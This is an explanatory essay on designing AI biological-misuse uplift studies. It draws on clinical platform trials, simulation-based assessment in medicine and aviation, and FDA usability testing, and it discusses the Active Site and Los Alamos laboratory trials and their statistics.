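A platform trial tests several treatments for the same condition under one set of rules, and treatments can enter or leave while it runs. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* calls these rules a master protocol. They specify in advance how researchers will add a treatment, declare it superior or drop it for futility, which means it is unlikely to prove useful. A platform trial needs more preparation than an ordinary one, but researchers don't have to build a new network of hospitals, contracts and data systems for every drug.

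Researchers started drafting the protocol for RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, on 9 March 2020 and randomised the first patient only ten days later. Over two years, the trial tested 14 treatments in adults, with more than 45,000 patients (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*).

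It opened with four treatments that shared a usual-care control group, and it assigned twice as many patients to that group as to each treatment. The steroid dexamethasone was compared with 4,321 of the control patients, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, and the antiviral combination lopinavir–ritonavir with 3,424, largely the same people.

An independent committee examined the results about every two weeks, while the researchers running the trial did not see them. Checking results repeatedly can raise the risk of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing, ten interim tests at the usual 5% threshold give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The RECOVERY committee had no rigid stopping rule, but it planned not to recommend stopping for benefit unless deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. With a threshold that strict, even twenty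 looks would barely raise the rate of false positives.

The RECOVERY trial closed its lopinavir–ritonavir arm on 29 June 2020, before reaching the planned 2,000 patients, and continued testing other treatments. *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020) reports that 374 of 1,616 patients on the drugs died within 28 days (23%), compared with 767 of 3,424 under usual care (22%).

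RECOVERY had to resist pressure to reveal its interim results. In May 2020, a study of hospital records linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to higher mortality, and the UK regulator told RECOVERY to stop giving it to new patients and asked for the trial's unpublished death figures. The trial's independent committee, Sandercock and colleagues, refused to release them, and recruitment continued. By 4 June, the trial had enough data to rule out even a modest benefit, and the next day its journal retracted the study of hospital records. An uplift platform would need a similarly independent committee, because a developer about to launch a model would have an interest in early results.

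### REMAP-CAP and I-SPY 2: changing the odds of assignment

REMAP-CAP tests treatments for severe pneumonia, grouped into domains such as steroids or antivirals. A patient can enter several domains at once, and nearly half of its patients have done so, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* (2024). An uplift study could likewise randomly assign each participant both a model and a level of training in how to use it. Each participant would then provide evidence about the effects of both the model and the training.

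One domain compared drugs that calm the immune system in critically ill COVID-19 patients. In *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, Derde, Gordon and colleagues (2025) describe how statistical triggers set in advance determined which arms continued. The researchers closed the control arm in November 2020, when tocilizumab had proved better than no immune drug. They kept comparing the drugs with one another until April 2021, when anakinra met the trigger for inferiority. By then, 378 patients had been assigned to anakinra, and it had only a 46.6% probability of being better than control.

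Early conclusions can weaken as more data arrive. Tocilizumab and sarilumab met the trigger for equivalence, a probability above 90%, but that probability fell to 84.9% when the data were complete.

REMAP-CAP also allowed response-adaptive randomisation, which raises the odds of being assigned to a treatment as evidence for it accumulates. The breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 relied on this method more heavily. It assigned 20% of patients to the control arm and divided the rest according to which drugs looked most promising for their type of tumour. A drug "graduated" when it had at least an 85% predicted chance of beating the control in a later trial of 300 patients, according to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* adds that an arm could also close if its drug looked unlikely to succeed or if the arm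 reached a maximum size.

One of the graduates shows why an arm should contain only one new thing. The drug veliparib graduated in combination with carboplatin. *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* reports that a later trial separated their effects and found that adding veliparib to carboplatin did not increase the rate at which tumours disappeared. Active Site's menu of models has the same limitation, since its results can't show which model helped.

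Response-adaptive randomisation is less attractive for AI uplift studies than for clinical trials. In medicine, it gives more patients the treatment that seems to work, but a volunteer in an uplift study gains little from being assigned to the most helpful chatbot. The method can also increase the number of participants a trial needs. Fixed odds of assignment would usually be simpler and easier to interpret.

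### How many people a shared control saves

Testing four models in separate trials, with 75 people in each arm, takes 600 participants. If all four share a control arm of 75, it takes 375.

Enlarging the control arm saves more. Each person with AI provides information about one model, but each person in the control arm provides information about all four. Let n be the number of people assigned to each model, c the number in the control arm, and σ the standard deviation of the outcome. The variance of the estimated effect of one model is

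σ²/n + σ²/c

For k models and a fixed total of kn + c people, this variance is smallest when c = √k × n. With four models, the control arm should therefore be twice as large as each model's arm, the ratio RECOVERY used for its four initial treatments. All the designs below estimate each model's effect with at least the same precision.

| Design for four models | People per model | People in control | Total |
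|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials | 75 | 75 in each trial | 600 |
| Shared control, equal arms | 75 | 75 | 375 |
| Shared control, enlarged | 56 | 114 | 338 |

The square-root rule assumes that outcomes vary equally in every arm. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, outcomes vary more in the AI arms, and the best ratio for four models falls from 2 to about 1.1. Comparisons between models are also less precise with 56 people per arm than with 75. An unusually weak shared control arm would make all four models look better than they are. Four separate control arms would be unlikely to all err in the same direction.

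Sharing a control group also doesn't solve the Active Site trial's lack of statistical power. Detecting a doubling of its 6.6% completion rate would take about 440 people per arm, or 3,520 people to test four models in separate two-arm trials. Testing all four against one enlarged control group would reduce the total to 1,980, which is still about 13 times the size of the original trial.

### When the controls come from an earlier period

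These savings require the models to be in the trial at the same time. If a new model arrives after the control arm has finished, researchers may be tempted to compare it with the old control results. People who entered the control arm before a treatment became available are called non-concurrent controls.

Comparisons with old controls can mislead because success rates can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Better instructional videos might appear, or staff might replace an unreliable machine. Suppose such changes raise unaided success from 5% to 10%, and 20% of participants succeed with a new model. The model doubles the success rate, but would appear to quadruple it if compared with the old controls. A model that made no difference would appear to double the rate.

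Medical care changed in this way during REMAP-CAP. At enrolment, 67% of control patients were taking steroids, compared with 89% of those assigned to sarilumab. Steroids became more common after June 2020, when results from the RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone saved lives, and the control arm had closed by that November. In a simple comparison, some of the benefit of steroids could therefore look like an effect of sarilumab.

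Derde and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting separately for each two-week period. The method relies on treatments that stay in the trial long enough to connect the periods. The invented figures below show how it would work with an old AI model connecting them.

| Success rate | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5% | Not measured |
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | Not available | 30% |

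The old model doubled success in the early period. If it still doubles success later, unaided people would now succeed 10% of the time, so the new model triples the success rate. But if people have instead become better at using chatbots, unaided success may still be 5%, and the new model multiplies success by six. The adjusted estimate would then be half the true ratio.

The assumption is often reasonable for drugs such as tocilizumab, whose effects don't depend on patients becoming more skilled at using them, but it is much weaker for AI. Researchers should therefore keep assigning some new recruits to the control arm whenever they add a model. They can still use old controls in a secondary analysis. *Use of tocilizumab and sarilumab alone or in combination with corticosteroids* avoided the problem in REMAP-CAP by treating its results as three separate trials. It compared each drug with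 the control group, then compared the two drugs with each other using the later patients. This requires fewer assumptions but discards some information.

### Trials twice a year, or one that never stops

METR published a proposal by Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, for laboratory trials about twice a year. Each would test several models together. In a footnote, Righetti also imagined a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. It would keep recruiting people and observe how they perform as new models come out.

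Twice-yearly trials could need fewer people than a continuous trial, but they would start testing models later. They can test all the models from the previous six months against one control arm, so four models would need the 338 people calculated above. A model would wait an average of three months, and up to six, for the next trial to begin. A continuous trial could begin testing each model on release. But if releases were two months apart and each test lasted eight weeks, the tests would hardly overlap, so every model would need its own concurrent controls and the total would return to 600 people. The extra 262 people would cost about $3.3 million at the Active Site trial's average cost per participant. The true figure would probably be lower, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

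More frequent trials would not help much if the analysis stayed slow. The Active Site results appeared about six months after the last session. At that pace, results for a model released just after one trial began could take about 14 months: six until the next trial starts, two in the laboratory and six for the analysis. RECOVERY announced its dexamethasone results eight days after closing the dexamethasone arm, because its data systems and analysis were ready. An uplift platform might save more time by preparing its analysis in advance than by running an extra trial each year.

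Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people who can manage operations, harder to find than money. He compares the trial's $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two biology benchmarks. He suggests that AI companies could pool their funding or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

### Problems that drug platforms do not have

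Unlike patients in a clinical trial, volunteers in an uplift study can pass on solutions to later participants. If they post advice online, later recruits may find the tasks easier. Concurrent controls keep the comparison fair as long as both arms can find the advice. They don't help if a developer's training data includes the published tasks, because then only the AI arm benefits. Researchers would need to write new versions of the tasks, such as different DNA constructs to assemble, and pilot them to keep the difficulty similar.

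People get better at using AI, which makes it hard to compare results over time. Suppose 10% of people succeed with one model in January and 20% succeed with a newer one in July, while unaided success stays at 5%. Researchers can check how much of the ten-point rise is due to the newer model by also assigning some July recruits to the January model. If 14% of them succeed, four of the ten points must come from something other than the newer model, perhaps better prompting. An old model kept in the trial for this purpose could be called an anchor.

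An anchor works only if it stays unchanged and available, but developers often update or withdraw the models they host. Researchers could ask the developer to guarantee access to a fixed version, or use a model whose files they can download and keep. A downloadable model is safer, though it may be less capable than the best hosted ones, and people's skill with it may not improve at the same rate. The anchor also needs its own participants, so including it costs about as much as testing another new model.

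Slow outcomes limit what researchers can learn from interim results. RECOVERY measured deaths within 28 days and at its busiest recruited more than 500 patients a day, so early results could affect how later patients were treated. Active Site's participants all started together, so nobody was left to reassign when the final results came in. *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor* describes how I-SPY 2 updated its estimates using scans at weeks 3 and 12, before the final outcome was known. Uplift researchers could use intermediate milestones in the same way, but in the Active Site trial these were a poor guide to final success. Completions are also rare. With 56 people in an arm and a 5% success rate, only about three would finish. Interim results would therefore be most useful for detecting a very large effect, such as half of an AI arm finishing by the fourth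 week.

Righetti's proposal relies on developers tightening a hosted model's safeguards after a worrying trial result. He says these safeguards must be ready beforehand, since recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He also says the approach fails if the danger between trials is too great or the wait is too long.

Testing after release does not work for models that anyone can download, because the results cannot lead to better safeguards on the copies people already have. A developer could instead give researchers a private copy to test before release, using the platform's existing staff, tasks and control arm. An eight-week trial would delay the release by at least two months.

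## Simulation-based assessment in medicine and aviation: arguing from a test to the real task

Researchers who run AI uplift studies have to explain why success at harmless laboratory tasks is a guide to what someone could do in a real attack. Medical schools and airlines have a similar problem. They test doctors on plastic body parts and pilots in simulators because a beginner's mistake with a real patient or aircraft could kill somebody, but they want to know how these people will perform on the job.

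Researchers can validate a surrogate endpoint statistically only if they have trials that also measured the real outcome. Without such trials, they can set out a validity argument, an explicit chain of claims leading from a test score to a decision. Each claim needs evidence.

### Kane's four inferences

Michael Kane, an expert on educational testing, developed a widely used way to build a validity argument. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain it using the example of first-year hospital doctors learning lumbar puncture, which means inserting a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. The doctors practise on a model, and an instructor then scores each of them with a checklist to decide who is ready to try the procedure on a real patient under supervision.

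Kane divides the reasoning from score to decision into four inferences. The table shows what each one assumes in this example, and the evidence that Cook and Hatala found for a published checklist.

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence for the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score accurately records what the doctor did | Experts agreed on the items after analysing the procedure step by step |
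| Generalisation | The doctor would score similarly with another assessor or another simulated patient | Different assessors gave similar scores |
| Extrapolation | Doctors who score higher perform better on real patients | Experienced doctors scored higher, and the checklist picked up important errors in real procedures |
| Implications | Acting on the scores does more good than harm | One study counted the practice attempts doctors needed to become competent on the model |

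Cook and Hatala judge this evidence good enough for a supervised first attempt. The main gap is in extrapolation, because nobody had directly compared performance on the model with performance on patients. They would fill it by tracking the doctors' performance on the wards. They would require more evidence from an examiner who wanted to use the checklist to certify neurologists to work alone. That examiner would have to test people on simulated patients of different ages and builds, and show a closer match between their scores and their performance with real patients.

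A test is therefore valid only for particular uses of its scores. Doctors use a blood test for prostate-specific antigen to monitor men after treatment for prostate cancer, but they no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it causes many false alarms and needless biopsies. According to *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a checklist for setting up a surgical robot is good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them. Similarly, an uplift result could justify funding a larger trial without justifying releasing a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers say what further evidence they would need before extending their findings to other people, tasks or AI systems.

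Assessors should write down their assumptions before they collect evidence, or they may test the easy ones and neglect the important ones. Of 417 studies of simulation-based tests that Cook and Hatala discuss, 306 compared experienced people with less experienced ones, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. Such comparisons are weak support for a test, because senior doctors would do better than students on a stitching test even if it really measured sterile technique. But if the senior doctors did no better, that would be strong evidence against the test.

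### Why one task is not enough

A doctor who handles a simulated heart attack well may handle a simulated asthma attack badly. Medical educators call this case specificity, and it makes a single task a poor measure of general ability.

Let p be the share of the variation in single-task scores that comes from stable differences in people's ability. If the rest varies independently from task to task, averaging over k tasks divides it by k:

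reliability over k tasks = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/k)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects stable ability. If p is 20%, reliability is 0.20 with one task, 0.56 with five and 0.75 with twelve. It takes 16 tasks to reach 0.80, which many examiners regard as sufficient, according to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*.

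Real clinical examinations come close to these figures. Candidates move between stations, each with a different simulated case. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* gives a reliability of about 0.56 for examinations with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for those with more. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) reports an average reliability of 0.66 across stations and 0.78 across the items within a station. We would expect this pattern if candidates' performance depends partly on the case.

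Some studies don't find that more stations are better. Peng, Luo and colleagues, in *Impact of station number and duration time per station*, found the highest reliability, 0.88, in examinations with five to ten short stations. But they compared different examinations with different candidates, so their result doesn't show that adding stations to an examination makes it less reliable. In a Korean examination with eight cases, most of the variation came from individual checklist items and at most about 2% came from cases (*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*).

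Adding assessors usually helps much less than adding tasks. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) reports on hands-on science tests, such as finding out which paper towel holds the most water. Trained assessors agreed closely, but pupils' performance varied a lot from one task to the next. The same was true of job tests in the US Navy and Marine Corps. In the example above, if 60 of the 80 percentage points of unstable variation come from people being better at some tasks than others, even an unlimited number of assessors would raise the reliability of a single task only from 0.20 to 0.25.

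Shavelson and colleagues also found that pupils scored differently depending on whether they were, for example, watched doing the experiment, given a computer simulation or asked short written questions. This is another reason not to expect novices' answers to biology questions to match their results in the laboratory.

Some of the apparent variation between tasks may really be variation between days. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* acknowledges this criticism from Cronbach and others. If pupils do each task only once, researchers can't tell whether a pupil was bad at the task or had a bad day.

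An uplift study estimates an average effect instead of ranking individuals, so differences between people matter less as the arms get larger. Adding participants doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few tasks. Suppose AI's true effect varies between possible tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five tasks chosen at random, the estimated average effect would have a standard error of about 4.5 points (10 ÷ √5), even with a million participants. Halving that error would take 20 tasks.

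### From simulator scores to patients

Across 33 studies that scored clinicians both in simulators and at work, with 1,203 participants, simulator scores had a pooled correlation of 0.51 with how clinicians behaved with patients (95% interval 0.38 to 0.62). The correlation with patients' outcomes was only 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.47), based on five studies. Simulator scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in clinicians' behaviour and about 6% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The second figure may be lower partly because a patient's health depends on much more than one clinician's skill. Many of the studies reported only correlations as evidence that the simulator scores were valid.

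*Simulation versus real-world performance*, by Weersink, Hall and colleagues, tested the extrapolation inference directly by comparing Canadian emergency medicine trainees' scores on simulated and real resuscitations. The correlation was 0.63, but only 17 of the 28 doctors had enough data, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.85. The doctors also had a say in which real cases counted, and these cases differed from the simulated ones.

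These correlations show how well a simulator ranks people, whereas an uplift study estimates the effect of a treatment. Trials of simulator training are a closer comparison, because researchers can measure the effect of the same training in the simulator and on patients. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) found that the benefit of competency-based training over other simulation training was large for skills but small for behaviour in practice and for patients. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* compared simulator training with no training and found gains of 0.81 standard deviations in clinicians' behaviour and 0.50 in patient outcomes.

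The evidence on patient outcomes is also weaker. In obstetric and gynaecological surgery, simulation training improved skill scores by 0.85 standard deviations, but only three studies, with 156 people in total, measured complications. Their pooled odds ratio was 0.78 (interval 0.42 to 1.45). *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* rates this evidence as very low quality.

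If AI assistance follows the same pattern, uplift will be larger on simulated tasks than on real ones. But the pattern may not hold, because AI might help most with the parts of a project that the simulation leaves out.

### Flight simulators and their approved uses

Flight instructors can measure directly how much simulator practice helps in an aircraft. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of flying hours saved per hour in the simulator:

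transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) ÷ S

In the ratio (C − E) ÷ S, C is the flying time pupils need to reach a set standard without the simulator, E is the flying time they need after using it, and S is the time they spend in it. For example, if pupils need ten hours of flying without a simulator but seven after six hours in one, the ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 6, or 0.5.

The ratio usually falls as pupils spend longer in the simulator. If another six hours in the simulator save only one more hour of flying, the ratio is 0.33 for all twelve hours but only 0.17 for the last six. At $100 an hour for the simulator and $400 for the aircraft, each six hours in the simulator costs $600, but the first six save $1,200 of flying and the last six only $400.

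A more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily give better results. *Simulation‐based education* warns that simulation can give students a false sense of security whether it is highly realistic or not. Neither of the two reviews of medical training above found a design feature that consistently made training more effective, although Vermylen and colleagues say that many of the studies they reviewed compared different simulators. These findings are only indirect evidence about realism. It may matter more whether a simulator reproduces the cues and decisions of the particular task. A cardboard cockpit might be good enough for learning the order of a checklist but not for practising a landing in a crosswind.

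Realism can also matter more for a test than for training. Leaving a hard part of the job out of a simulator may make little difference to what trainees learn, but a test on that simulator may pass people who can't do the job.

Aviation regulators deal with this by approving simulators for specific uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration compares a simulator's responses with data from the type of aircraft it represents, grades the simulator, and specifies the tasks it can be used for. An experienced airline pilot can qualify on a new type of aircraft entirely in a simulator of the highest grade, but a beginner can't get a licence without flying a real aircraft.

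### The argument for the Active Site tasks

Suppose a developer wanted to conclude from the Active Site trial that LLMs like those of mid-2025 would give novices little help in making a dangerous virus, and to release a similar model without extra safeguards on that basis. Hong and colleagues don't make this claim, but trials like theirs are meant to inform such decisions. Kane's framework shows what the developer would have to assume.

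Scoring is the strongest part of the argument. Two couriers with no role in the assessment collected the samples, and staff scored samples from both arms together. They counted living cells with instruments and checked DNA against the target by sequencing. The researchers changed some thresholds during the study, but did so blind. Participants had unlimited attempts, so someone who eventually got lucky could count as a success. That would be a flaw in a test of a surgeon, but an attacker might need to succeed only once.

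**Generalisation.** The primary outcome depends on only three tasks, which the researchers chose to model one procedure rather than sampling at random from everything an attacker might have to do. The results suggest that some ability carries over between tasks. Across both arms, 26 people succeeded at cloning and 23 at virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other within each arm, about four people would have managed both, but at least nine did. This implies a correlation between the two tasks of at least 0.35 in the internet arm and 0.17 in the LLM arm, though these figures are very rough. If 20% of the variation is stable, as in the earlier example, three tasks have a reliability of only 0.43.

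**Extrapolation.** Active Site supplied the laboratory and everything in it, but an attacker would first have to find premises, buy equipment and obtain materials without attracting attention.

Separating the tasks was partly a safety measure, since it kept participants from combining the products into anything dangerous. In a real project, each step has to work with whatever the previous one produced.

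The cloning task was simpler than cloning usually is in practice. Participants received the sequences of 17 ready-made DNA fragments and two target plasmids (small rings of DNA), so they had to choose the right fragments but didn't have to design them.

These simplifications made the work easier, while a ban on studying at home made it harder. The effect on measured uplift is less obvious. For example, suppose 5% of people can do the laboratory work with or without an LLM, and an LLM raises their chance of setting up a working laboratory from 10% to 30%. The LLM then triples the success rate for the whole project, from 0.5% to 1.5%, but a trial in a supplied laboratory would find no uplift. If setting up a laboratory depends mainly on money and contacts, however, an LLM might add very little.

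An accurate estimate of uplift isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. The developer would also need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how much harm they could do and how much the safeguards would hinder legitimate users. Nobody has shown that developers who act on uplift trials make better decisions. Medical educators rarely check this either. *What counts as validity evidence?* (2014) found evidence about the consequences of testing in fewer than 10% of 217 studies.

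The weakest step in the argument is extrapolating from separate tasks in a supplied laboratory to a complete project. A larger trial of the same tasks would estimate uplift on those tasks more precisely, but wouldn't strengthen this step.

### No attackers to follow up

A hospital can check its simulator scores against a surgeon's later operations, and an airline can send an examiner on a pilot's flights, but uplift researchers can't check their test results against how attackers perform in real attacks.

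Researchers could still test parts of the extrapolation, for example by asking working molecular biologists to attempt the Active Site tasks under the same rules. If most of them failed too, the tasks would probably be measuring something other than competence, such as how well people cope with an unfamiliar inventory. If they succeeded, their success would support the extrapolation only a little, for the same reason that senior doctors' higher scores provide only a little support.

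A more informative study would have novices carry out an entire harmless project, including planning it and ordering the materials. Researchers could then see whether people who had done well on separate tasks were more likely to finish the project, and whether an LLM helped more with the whole project than with the separate tasks. This still wouldn't show how people behave when they have to avoid detection.

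Defenders of uplift trials can reply that historical cases and expert judgement fill some of the gap. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. The cult had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that an experienced government anthrax researcher had sent them.

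These cases support the assumption in laboratory trials that lack of skill is a real barrier. But Aum's failure also shows that getting the right starting material matters, and the Active Site trial didn't test that step. There are very few such cases, the best-known ones all happened before LLMs, and some failed attempts may remain unknown.

Experts can estimate the difficulty of steps that no trial can include. But the forecasters surveyed for the Active Site trial greatly overestimated how many people with LLMs would finish. They may still have been right that LLMs would multiply the completion rate by about 2.25, since the trial was too small to rule that out. They were predicting the outcome of a harmless experiment with published rules, and could later check their forecasts. Forecasts about a real attack are likely to be less accurate, and people can rarely check them.

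Expert judgement would be more useful if researchers asked for a separate estimate for each step the test leaves out, such as obtaining materials or combining the results of earlier work, instead of a single figure for the whole attack. Readers could then see which estimate most affects the conclusion, and replace it with data if someone finds a harmless way to test that step.

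## Medical-device usability testing: finding where users fail

Makers of medical devices use simulations to find flaws in the device, whereas medical schools use them to assess doctors' competence. If patients misread a blood glucose meter and inject too much insulin, the manufacturer can't retrain everyone who bought one, so it has to find such mistakes before the meter goes on sale and change the design to prevent them. At the end of development, manufacturers run a human factors validation test to show that the intended users can operate the finished device without serious errors.

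The standard American procedure comes from FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised this guidance on 3 August 2026, but *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that FDA's expectations for validation testing have not fundamentally changed. The international standard IEC 62366-1 has very similar requirements, according to the Johner Institute, though it calls the final test a summative evaluation.

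### Taking a blood glucose meter through the process

The manufacturer starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists each task, the errors people could make and the harm that could follow. For a handheld blood glucose meter, FDA lists seven tasks: inserting a test strip, pricking a finger, putting blood on the strip, waiting, reading the number, interpreting it and deciding what to do. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. Reading the number is critical because a patient may base an insulin dose on it. FDA advises manufacturers to set priorities by the severity of the harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate. Manufacturers find many errors only by watching people use the device.

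The manufacturer then decides who should take part. Patients and nurses would count as separate groups, because they have different knowledge and may make different mistakes. Diabetes can damage eyesight and nerves, so some patients should have these problems. Company employees should almost never take part.

While the meter is still in development, the manufacturer can try rough versions on a few people and ask them to think aloud. Participants in the validation test may not think aloud, because people don't normally describe what they are doing as they do it. They use the final design, in realistic conditions such as dim light, after the same training that buyers would get. Some time must pass between training and testing, since people forget. The instructions are available, but nobody tells participants to read them.

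Suppose three of 15 patients in a test hold a blood glucose meter upside down and read a normal 102 as a high 201, which could lead them to inject insulin they don't need. None of them notices the mistake, and all three say the meter was easy to use. Observers therefore have to record errors themselves instead of relying on participants' opinions. They also record close calls, such as a fourth patient who starts to misread the number and then turns the meter the right way up.

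Interviews after the test help establish the cause, which here is that nothing on the meter shows which way up it goes. A warning in the manual would be the weakest remedy, because people lose manuals and forget warnings. The agency prefers a change to the design, such as a shape that people can hold comfortably only one way up. The manufacturer then has to test the change, and can't promise to fix the problem in a later version instead.

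Redesign cannot eliminate every error. In one of the agency's examples, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, although they have read the warning and know the risk of infection. They explain, "That's just not how I do it." Changing the meter would probably not change their habits, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection, so the remaining risk is acceptable.

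### Why 15 users, and what 15 users can't show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group, so a test of a meter for both patients and nurses would need at least 30. The FDA's main evidence for this recommendation is a study of office software.

Software designers had commonly tested with only five people. Human Factors International traces this custom to research from 1993 in which a user had, on average, a 31% chance of running into any given problem. If p is that chance and n is the number of users, then

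expected share of problems found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.31, five users would find about 84% of the problems. But the formula assumes all problems are equally easy to find. If each user had a 60% chance of running into any given problem in one half of the set and a 5% chance for any in the other half, the average would be about the same, but five users would find only 61% of the problems.

Faulkner tested the custom of using five participants in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). She had 60 people use the software, a weekly time sheet system according to Fox (2015), and then drew 100 random samples of each of several sizes from the 60. Samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst found only 55%. With 15 people, the average was 97% and the worst sample found 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points.

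A time sheet is very different from a medical device. The percentages also count only problems that at least one of the 60 people ran into, and more often than not, a problem that affects one user in a hundred would affect none of them. FDA acknowledges that real users and problems vary too much for anyone to calculate a correct sample size, and describes 15 participants as a practical minimum. According to a summary by the consultancy Research Collective, the changes FDA lists for August 2026 concern definitions and documentation, so 15 appears to remain the customary minimum.

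The table shows the chance that an error occurs at least once in a test, if users make it independently of one another.

| Share of users who make the error | 5 users | 15 users | 60 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 45% |

A test with 15 users is likely to reveal common errors, but it has only about a 54% chance of revealing an error that 5% of users make. It is also too small to estimate error rates reliably. If three of the 15 users misread the meter, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 4% to 48%. If nobody makes an error, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, because a test of 15 users would miss an error that common about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need 299 users without an error.

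Manufacturers can accept this imprecision because they don't set a maximum acceptable error rate. A single dangerous error with a clear cause in the design is enough reason to change the design, whether 4% or 48% of buyers would make that error.

### Turning the method round for misuse

Device makers look for the steps where users fail so they can make those steps easier. Misuse researchers can use the same method to find the steps where novices fail without AI, which are barriers to misuse, and then test which of those barriers AI removes.

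| Part of the process | Device maker | Misuse researcher using a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Critical task | A mistake could seriously injure someone | A mistake would stop the project |
| Observation | Errors and close calls | Errors, and what helped people correct them |
| Interview | What in the design caused the error? | What did the person not know or not notice? |
| What remains | Errors that no practical redesign would prevent | Barriers that people with AI still can't overcome |

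Close calls would be especially informative. Suppose a novice is about to throw away a dish of healthy cells, but sends the LLM a photograph and changes her mind. An observer would see that the LLM had prevented a mistake that might have delayed her by a week, while completion rates would show only that she carried on.

Device testers' caution about thinking aloud also applies to AI uplift studies. A participant who has to explain why she trusts an answer may check it more carefully than she otherwise would. Researchers could ask for explanations at the end of the session and rely on chat logs and video until then.

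The arithmetic of small samples also applies to misuse studies, but there the rare event to worry about is a success. Even if none of 15 novices with AI completes a task, up to 18% of such novices might be able to. A small study therefore can't show that a model is safe, though it can show how AI helps people.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The closest example in biology is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the December 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory, and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other five to use the internet alone. Participants had about three days to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. They worked separately under observation, and anyone who failed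 could try once more.

| Result | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are compatible with uplift, but chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about a quarter of the time. With five people per arm, a significant result requires at least four more successes in one arm than in the other. The daily records are more useful for finding barriers. At the first attempt, nine of the ten people got through the first day, five of those failed on the second, and everyone who reached the third day completed it. A larger study could concentrate on the second day's work.

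The researchers also learned from watching people use the AI. In early trials they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, expecting novices to find spoken or visual instructions easier. Participants found this version distracting and mostly went back to text. Its answers also repeatedly included an instruction to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix this, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

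Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge such studies by statistical power alone. They argue that a formal test of whether uplift occurred has little value because participants differ so much in aptitude and motivation and success is so hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as success rates. They also recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that every participant provides data on every segment.

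As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the AI group should be about as large as 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. They don't claim that ten people are enough. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, which is more than the 77 in the Active Site trial. The basis for this rule is weak because an attacker's chance of giving up need not resemble a novice's chance of succeeding. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of at least one success.

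### Why description needs a comparison group

Without a comparison group, a descriptive study can't show that AI caused anyone's success. A novice who overcomes a problem after asking a chatbot might have found the same advice in a video. Her own account in an interview isn't reliable evidence either, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR found with experienced programmers. Device makers don't need a control group because they are testing only whether people make dangerous errors with the device, not how the same people would have done without it.

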